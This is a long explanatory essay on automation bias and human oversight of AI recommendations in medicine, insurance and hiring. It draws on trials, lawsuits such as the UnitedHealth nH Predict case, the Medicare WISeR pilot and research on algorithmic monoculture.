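Experimenters can plant errors in recommendations so that they know which ones are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The researchers chose how often the system erred, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes a real product would cause.

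In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

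In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for those given sound advice. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for those given sound advice.

The Pakistani trial, however, had no group without AI. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, so part of the gap between the groups may be due to the other physicians lacking good advice on three of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. So wrong advice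 does more harm than the absence of good advice, though the Pakistani trial can't show how much more.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a way to reduce the damage. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light is also a machine's recommendation. A physician who rejects advice because the light is red may be checking no more than before, and would be no better protected if the light were wrong.

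### Recruiters given biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, examined bias that reviewers might not notice in a single case. The researchers recruited people online in the United States and analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 of them. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were matched for quality. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

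Without AI, or with AI that recommended both groups equally, participants showed no significant preference. For high-status jobs, they favoured White candidates 49 per cent of the time without recommendations, 90 per cent when the simulated AI recommended only White candidates, and 9 per cent when it recommended only the other group. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on how real language models had ranked similar CVs, the difference between participants' choices and the AI's preferences wasn't statistically significant. Even participants who called the recommendations poor often shifted towards them.

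These participants had little reason to resist the recommendations. The four candidates were equally good, so a recommendation was a convenient way to break the tie, and participants who followed it still picked suitable people. The discrimination is visible only across many decisions, and each participant made four. A busy recruiter may be in the same position, but the study is weaker evidence of what happens when the software prefers a visibly worse candidate.

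*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a rather different result from professionals. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Participants earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. One group had no AI, another had a "generic" system that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and the third had a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

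Participants followed both systems equally, but not closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard software's advice, rather than automation bias.

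The advice still affected who was chosen. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. These professionals often departed from the software's recommendations, so an auditor who looked only at how often they did so would have missed its influence.

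The two studies' results may differ partly because the professionals had to state their own preferences before they saw any recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies in which people followed advice less if they had made a provisional judgement first. The professionals also knew that the generic system could discriminate, whereas Wilson and colleagues hid the purpose of their experiment.

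None of these experiments, in medicine or hiring, describes a penalty for overriding the software, so they provide little evidence on whether people follow recommendations to avoid blame. That evidence comes mainly from interviews and from cases such as the Polish job centres.

### Reviewers who push back

Reviewers in real workplaces sometimes correct software well. The best-known example is a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the software display some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the hotline's screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners had other information about the families, which evidently gave them enough reason to make the extra effort to override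 the recommendation.

Newer field evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of CVs and contact people about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they may use or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each method of finding candidates, they divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means parity.

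Recruiters were free to ignore the AI, and their selections were more balanced than its top suggestions. If they had contacted the candidates at the top of the AI's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. Among the people they chose from the list, it was 0.79. Recruiters who used the list usually then searched the database themselves, and the ratio for their final selections was 0.85, compared with 0.81 for vacancies where recruiters skipped the list.

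Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult they thought the vacancy was, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.81 may reflect the vacancies rather than the method. Kaya also works for Jobindex. It's unclear whether a more balanced list is more accurate, because the company doesn't know whom employers hired. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps unconsciously, but the search results hid names, photographs and gender.

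The arrangement at Jobindex is nearly the opposite of the Polish one, and the AI's list there counts as advice under the burden test. The workflow didn't require recruiters to choose from the list, and they skipped it for more than a third of vacancies. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy, which left plenty of room to add their own candidates.

### Do oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable?

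Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to review them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) writes that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against risks such as algorithmic bias. Whether such a review has legal weight is a different question from whether it works.

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. As a result, Green argues, the policies give agencies and the public a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that an official will catch its mistakes, then blame the official for missing them. Green would require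 the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly concludes that institutions should rely on human monitors only where someone has proved that those monitors prevent harm in the case at hand.

Green's first step, the claim that review fails in general, is arguably too sweeping. The Allegheny screeners and the Danish recruiters improved on what the software gave them, and the trial with traffic lights suggests that design can help others do so. Green's demand for evidence still applies, because an agency can't know whether its staff resemble reviewer A or reviewer B until it checks.

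Others defend oversight for reasons besides catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, connects it with accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. A claimant may want a person to hear her out even if that person rarely changes the result. This argument has some force if the reviewer listens and has the power to act, but much less if an official approves files too quickly to read them. A rule that requires only a human signature allows either kind of review.

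Green's second step is harder to assess. The experiments show that reviewers often let errors through, but not that agencies buy worse software because a reviewer is there. Testing that would require comparing the software agencies adopt with and without an oversight rule. Green's argument also doesn't imply that institutions should drop human review. Without reviewer A, there would be 100 errors in the example instead of 60, and the agency would still have to explain why it was using the software.

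## How an AI finding becomes a diagnosis with consequences

A recommendation about what is wrong with a patient becomes a diagnosis when a doctor accepts it, and people who have never met the patient then act on it. A surgeon books an operating theatre, an insurer pays for treatments that fit the diagnosis, an employer grants sick leave, and a benefits office may accept that the patient cannot work. Most of them cannot examine the patient, so they rely on the doctor's authority to name the illness. A patient who is told that nothing is wrong has no treatment to claim and a weak case for leave, however ill she feels.

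The diagnosis also goes into the patient's record, and later clinicians start from it. A doctor who reads "panic disorder" in the notes may take the next episode of chest pain less seriously, so a wrong entry can cause further mistakes years later. Models also use these entries as data. Obermeyer and colleagues found that predicting a patient's number of chronic conditions was fairer than predicting cost, but a record contains only the conditions that somebody diagnosed.

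AI findings enter this process in three ways. A clinician may review the finding, the finding may determine how thoroughly clinicians look, or the software may issue the result itself.

### Advice to a clinician

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice under severe time pressure. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other medical providers reviewed 12 simulated cases of injured children and judged whether each child needed a blood transfusion or an intervention by a neurosurgeon. They had no AI support for some cases, a display summarising the patient's information for others, and the same kind of summary followed by a recommendation for the rest. The researchers simulated the AI and made some of its recommendations wrong.

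Participants decided correctly more often with both the summary and the recommendation than with no support, and took no longer. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. But the two displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't establish that the recommendation made the difference. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view, and some used it to check their judgment. Others thought it lacked nuance or might bias them.

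In this arrangement, the AI finding takes effect only when a clinician adopts it, but the record may not show that this is how the diagnosis was made. Unless the hospital also stores the AI's recommendation, a later doctor who reads "no brain injury" cannot tell whether a colleague reached that conclusion independently or took it from the AI.

### What the courts may make of it

The clinician who adopts a finding can also be sued over it. In an American malpractice case, the patient generally must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this caused harm. A doctor who follows bad advice cannot normally escape liability by blaming the software, because the standard applies to the doctor. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019 that this encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm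 what they would have done anyway. But a doctor who rejects good advice may leave a record of a warning that proved correct.

Two experiments with members of the public suggest how jurors might treat these situations. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor's choice of drug dose harmed a patient. AI software had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. They did not similarly favour doctors for rejecting advice to give unusual care, which suggests that the public may be less hostile to following unusual AI advice than Price and colleagues' argument implies.

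In an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had just over 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56 per cent sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little protection, as the share fell only to 50 per cent when the AI had missed the bleed too. It rose to 73 per cent when the AI had found the bleed. In the cancer case, the share rose similarly, from about 65 to 79 per cent, when the AI had found the tumour.

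McLaughlin and Spiess include this kind of extra penalty in their model. In the earlier discharge example, harm at home counted as a loss of 4 and the doctor's limit was 0.20. If the AI's warning raised that loss in proportion to the rise in the jurors' verdicts, from 56 to 73, the loss would be about 5.2 and the limit would fall to 0.16, so the doctor would discharge fewer patients.

Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case from 73 to 49 per cent, but made less difference in the cancer case. A hospital that knows its software's error rates could therefore help its radiologists by recording them. However, the participants responded individually to short stories, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and many claims never reach a jury. The radiologist in the story had also missed a real abnormality.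 Few patients sue over an unnecessary scan, so fear of liability probably pushes radiologists to accept the AI's warnings more than its reassurance.

### A score that decides how many doctors look

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, run from Lund University, tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

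Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

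The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results from January 2026:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
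|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, and they succeeded. Headlines reported a 12 per cent fall, from 93 cancers to 82, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

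Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* summarises earlier analyses of the trial, which found that screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Having one radiologist read every scan instead of two would cut the workload by 50 per cent, so most women in the AI group must have had only one reader.

The AI score and the cut-off determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's scan, and no radiologist made that choice for her individually. The score was therefore a quasi-institutional decision about procedure, even though a radiologist still judged every scan. A woman whose scan scored 9 lost the chance for a second reader to notice a tumour the first had missed. She would not have known, because the examination felt the same.

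The trial gives hospitals good grounds for letting AI decide how many radiologists read a scan, because it tested the whole procedure and not just the software's predictions. Its results support screening programmes that keep the same arrangement, but not ones that use the score to remove the remaining radiologist. The results also don't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from marking suspicious areas. Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening, and the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, describes the first step as little more than adding software to existing IT systems. An institution can therefore hand over the decision about how many doctors look at a scan through what seems to be a technical upgrade.

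### When the software issues the result

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), software that detects the condition from photographs of the eyes without a clinician interpreting them. A staff member at an ordinary clinic takes the photographs. If they are good enough, the software either reports more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye specialist, or gives a negative result and advises another screening in 12 months.

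In the trial behind the authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Among those with usable images, it detected about 87 per cent of people who had the condition and cleared about 91 per cent of those who did not. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the condition. At these rates, the software would refer 174 of the 200 and miss 26. It would also refer 72 people without the condition.

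The software decides mainly through its negative results. A specialist will examine everyone with a positive result and can discover the 72 false alarms. The other 754 people go home, including the 26 whose disease the software missed, and nobody checks their eyes until the next screening, usually a year later, if they return for it.

The FDA requires the manufacturer of this kind of device to supply clinical evidence of the device's error rates under the expected conditions of use, provide training for the people who take the photographs, and test whether the training works. The manufacturer must also identify which technical changes could affect safety or effectiveness. The original authorisation covered only adults aged 22 and over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. These restrictions resemble the limits on a professional licence, since they specify which patients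 the system may be used on and in what circumstances.

The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them. IDx, the company behind the eye-screening system, had already said it would take responsibility for the system's performance. Such commitments let an injured patient pursue the developer instead of a clinician who never saw the images. But courts do not have to follow a medical association's policy, and a company's promise about its software does not cover a clinic's mistakes, such as taking poor photographs or forgetting to send a referral.

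### Where no clinician is available

Software that issues results is most attractive where specialists are scarcest. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) examine its use in sub-Saharan Africa. They define an autonomous diagnostic agent by three conditions: it analyses a patient's clinical data without real-time input from a clinician, it produces an output for someone to act on, and no mandatory human review comes between the output and the action. A hospital may meet the third condition unintentionally if its staff are too busy to review the software's output.

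Programmes in Tanzania have deliberately automated the search for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The software they have used, CAD4TB, can work at remote sites with no trained reader. An early validation study found that, given one patient with tuberculosis and one without, the software would give the patient with tuberculosis the higher score 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. As with eye screening, a false alarm leads to further tests, while a person whose case is missed goes home and may infect others.

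In Zambia, researchers validated software for eye disease and tuberculosis before it entered clinical use. Brown and Yamoah argue that neither the validation studies nor the later documentation addressed whether patients knew about the software or could ask a person to check its result. In Ghana, telephone companies and health platforms offer chatbots that ask about symptoms and recommend whether to seek care.

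The Ghanaian chatbots are a weaker example of an institutional decision than the X-ray software. A chatbot's advice does not start treatment or enter a hospital record, and the user may ignore it. But the advice can still keep someone from going to a clinic, where a doctor might have made a diagnosis.

Brown and Yamoah propose three requirements. Patients should be told in plain language that software has analysed their data, they or a clinician should be able to obtain human review before anyone acts on the result, and patients should receive an explanation they can understand. Regulation is unlikely to impose these requirements soon. As of 2024, seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had implemented formal AI regulation. Brown and Yamoah therefore suggest that hospitals and health ministries write the requirements into their purchasing contracts.

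The demand for human review is the hardest to meet. Brown and Yamoah would treat any system without it as below a basic standard, however accurate. But where there is no radiologist, the alternative to an unreviewed result may be a wait of weeks or no result at all, and delay is dangerous with an infectious disease. A programme could send disputed scans to a radiologist elsewhere, or have a person check a sample of negative results. Disclosure is much easier, and a shortage of doctors does not justify omitting it. The number of patients unaware of the software is unknown, because the article draws on earlier studies and policy documents and includes no patient interviews.

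### Better diagnoses and the authority to make them

The case for requiring a doctor's review weakens if the doctor is less accurate than the software, and recent results suggest this is the case. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and decisions about care. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) explains that the tests included actual emergency cases, which the researchers scored at three points between a patient's arrival and admission.

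Microsoft published a larger comparison in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that work like a medical panel. It starts with a patient's complaint, asks questions, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it was right in 83.2 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent. The tests it ordered would have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians'.

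Inc. Russia points out that specialists, who would normally handle such difficult cases, did not take part. The physicians also had no colleagues to consult. The comparison therefore shows that the system beats a generalist working alone, which is common in medicine but not how hospitals usually treat their hardest patients.

Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) describes how the study's emergency cases differ from the patients an emergency department sees. The cases came from the records of admitted patients, and each had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Most people who arrive at an emergency department are harder to classify, and some have nothing seriously wrong. When the system asked for information missing from the file, other software could make up a plausible answer. The study measured whether the diagnosis was correct but did not measure whether the patient recovered.

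The diagnoses used as correct answers also came from hospital records. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases in the wider collection and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13 of them (18 per cent). The other records may contain fewer errors, depending on how the researchers chose the 71. But a system that disagrees with a recorded diagnosis is sometimes right, and scoring it against the record counts its correct answer as a mistake.

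A doctor's authority rests partly on judgement, so a hospital has a reason to give more weight to software that judges better, and a doctor who overrules it needs a better reason than seniority. But accuracy is only part of a doctor's role. A doctor who diagnoses a patient also decides when to stop testing, explains the result, deals with its effects and answers to a licensing body if the work was careless. A simulation ends when the system names the disease, so it doesn't cover what happens afterwards. With an error rate of about one in five, a hospital also needs a way to find the wrong diagnoses before it treats people for them.

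Researchers have begun to study these systems with real patients. Inc. Russia reports that Google and Beth Israel tested a system called AMIE during urgent-care visits while doctors watched in real time. Microsoft plans to give patients at the same hospital MAI-DxO's recommendations alongside their ordinary care and compare those recommendations with doctors' decisions.

### From diagnosis to payment

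A correct diagnosis may still not get a patient treated, because an insurer can accept the diagnosis and dispute how much care it justifies. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Nobody doubted the fractures, but UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, by a critic of the insurance industry, explains that the tool compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care they should need. According to the newsletter, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent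 of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target worked as described, the prediction clearly meets the burden test, even if staff only had to meet the target on average.

The complaint alleges that about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed their denials and that they won about 90 per cent of those appeals. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other 9,980 denials may include many correct ones. UnitedHealth also disputes that the AI made the denials. The 90 per cent figure therefore doesn't establish an error rate for the AI, although it has circulated as one.

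That dispute is central to the case. UnitedHealth's insurance documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. In 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' legal claims but let them argue that the company broke this promise by using AI. A physician's name on a denial may therefore not be enough to show that the company kept its promise if the AI prediction had in effect already determined the outcome.

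The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how its policies changed after it introduced the tool, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. The company must also produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the medical directors and care coordinators who make recommendations about the care at issue. These records could show whether staff were penalized for departing from the prediction. The court did not require the tool's source code, data or rules, so the plaintiffs will learn more about how the institution used the prediction than about how the software calculated it.

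The case was still a long way from a verdict in late 2026. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to seek permission to represent other patients as a class, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In September, it gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no ruling on a class and no judgment.

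Other insurers face similar claims. Humana, which also used nH Predict, is defending a class action. Cigna patients allege that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the patients asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people.

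### Medicare's approval pilot

UnitedHealth's tool operates in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Traditional Medicare rarely made doctors seek approval before treatment. But on 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a pilot called WISeR that requires approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states. Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS encouraged them to use AI.

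CMS says AI does not make the final decision to refuse payment. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that any recommendation against payment must come from a licensed clinician. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt this is enough, because busy clinicians may defer to the software.

The way CMS pays the companies creates a different problem. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the companies receive a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and poor quality scores reduce their pay. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an advocacy article from HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts their share at up to 25 per cent and cites a warning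 from CMS's actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

Appeals would remove that incentive only if they were common. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed only about 12 per cent of denials in 2023 and won slightly more than 80 per cent of those appeals, so roughly 10 denials in every 100 were reversed. If the same happened in WISeR, a company would keep its payment for about 90 of every 100 denials, justified or not, except where a doctor successfully resubmitted the request. Requiring a clinician's signature does not remove the incentive, because the clinician reviews cases for a company that earns more when it denies them.

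In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. This is compatible with CMS's position, because a rule that keeps AI from making the final decision does not prevent a public agency from transferring decisions to a private company, where people can still make every one of them.

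HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that researchers compared treatment in the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0 per cent in the pilot states relative to the others, and the other procedures by 19.5 per cent. CMS had chosen these services because it suspected waste, but the researchers could not tell whether the treatments patients no longer received were wasteful or necessary. They also measured the effect of the whole approval requirement, so the fall is only weak evidence of AI's effect in particular. Doctors may have stopped requesting some procedures simply because of the paperwork.

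Individual cases and official records show how wrong or late approval decisions can affect patients. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for a denial and another four for approval of an injection. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients, in about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Letters released in October show that CMS challenged four of the six companies. It told one that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days despite a three-day limit, and questioned another's pattern of denials. As Hanson notes, the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. The companies that replied mostly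 blamed a rushed start.

WISeR was still running when Hanson reported on it in November 2026. In July, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but the ban later stalled. The temporary spending law that kept the pilot going expires on 11 December, which gives Congress another chance to stop the pilot. CMS plans to continue it until the end of 2031 and may add services and regions.

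## How an applicant ranking becomes a rejection

An employer can turn down a job applicant without anyone deciding to, whereas an insurer that refuses to pay for treatment has to issue a denial, often with a clinician's name on it. Large employers receive more applications than their recruiters can read, so they use software to rank them. Many applicants miss out on the job because the recruiters stop reading before they get to them.

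### From a CV to a ranked list

After an applicant uploads a CV, the recruitment software parses it into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. Later steps use these fields, so a qualification that the software misses because of an unusual layout may not count. The applicant also answers knockout questions, such as whether they hold a nursing licence or may legally work in the country, and a disqualifying answer ends the application however good the CV is.

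The software then compares the remaining applications with the job advertisement and gives each a score or label. Recruiters see a list with the best matches at the top, open as many files as they have time for, and choose people to interview. The system sends everyone else a standard message, straight away or when the employer closes the vacancy.

A lawsuit against Workday, a Californian company whose software is used by more than 11,500 organisations, has revealed how some of these tools work. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Rita Lin quoted Workday's description of a feature called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from the advertisement and the application, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to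 Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two other features in the case. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants whom recruiters might reconsider.

The vendor builds the parser and the scoring model, the employer chooses the knockout questions, and the recruiter decides how far down the list to read. An applicant usually can't tell which of them ended the application. Jill Hughes, one of the people suing Workday, received rejections stating that she lacked a minimum requirement, but she says she met it, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The discrepancy could come from a badly worded knockout question, a parsing error or a standard message that the employer sends to everyone.

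### Rejection by position

In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, the recruiters read the top 50 files and rejected the other 950 people by position alone.

The software may even have recommended some of the applicants whose applications went unread. If it labelled 120 applications "strong" and recruiters read only 50 of those, the employer rejected 70 people whom its own software rated highly. The order of applications with the same label may depend on something as irrelevant as the date of application. An override rate would not count the 70 rejections, because no recruiter overrode a recommendation.

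Recruiters left files unread long before they had this software. If they read only 50, choosing them by score is better than taking the first 50 to arrive, provided the score measures relevant skills. But if employers all use the same model, an applicant can get a low score from every one of them, whereas someone who applies late to one job may apply early to the next.

It is hard to say how many job applications are rejected by software alone. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites a survey by MyPerfectResume, a company that helps people write CVs. It found that 73 per cent of employers use AI in hiring decisions, and that half say their tools automatically reject up to 50 per cent of applications before any human review. "Up to 50 per cent" includes an employer whose software rejects one application in a hundred. The figure also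 leaves out applicants who were not automatically rejected but whose files nobody opened.

### When employers share a ranking

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer rejects 70 per cent of them. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 0.028, so about 28 people get no interview. If all ten employers use the same ranking and the same cut-off, they reject the same 700 people.

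Each employer invites 300 people in both cases, and the average applicant gets three invitations. But when all ten employers share a ranking, 300 people receive ten invitations each and 700 receive none. Even partial sharing makes a difference. If five employers share a ranking and the other five decide independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.7 to the sixth power, so about 118 people get no interview.

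These figures exaggerate the contrast in two ways. Independent recruiters also tend to reject the same people. For example, an applicant without a nursing licence will fail at every hospital. And if ten employers pursue the same 300 people, most of those people will turn down most of their offers, so some employers will go further down the list.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can also leave employers worse off, even if it is more accurate than their recruiters. In an example with invented numbers, two employers each hire one of three applicants. One applicant is clearly the best, and the other two are equally good. A coin toss decides which employer chooses first. Each employer can use its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm ranks the best applicant first 60 per cent of the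 time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. For each recruiter the figures are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the two recruiters make their mistakes independently.

The table gives an employer's chance of hiring the best applicant.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses the algorithm | 40% | 47.5% |
| Employer uses a recruiter | 38% | 41.25% |

Each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, they miss the best applicant 20 per cent of the time, when the algorithm ranks that person last. If both use recruiters, the employer that chooses first misses the best applicant 50 per cent of the time. The other then has a 65 per cent chance of preferring that applicant to the one remaining alternative, so both miss only 17.5 per cent of the time (0.50 × 0.35). Two recruiters miss the best applicant less often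 than the shared algorithm because the second can correct the first one's mistake.

The loss disappears if the algorithm is much better than the recruiters. If it ranked the best applicant last only 10 per cent of the time, the two employers together would do better by sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the problem can arise but did not show that it is common.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single employer's arbitrary decision is usually not a moral wrong, as long as it isn't unlawful discrimination, because the applicant can apply elsewhere. They object when many employers repeat the same arbitrary decision, because this can exclude a person from much of working life without a strong enough justification for so serious a loss. One remedy they discuss is introducing some randomness, so that the same error does not exclude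 the same person everywhere.

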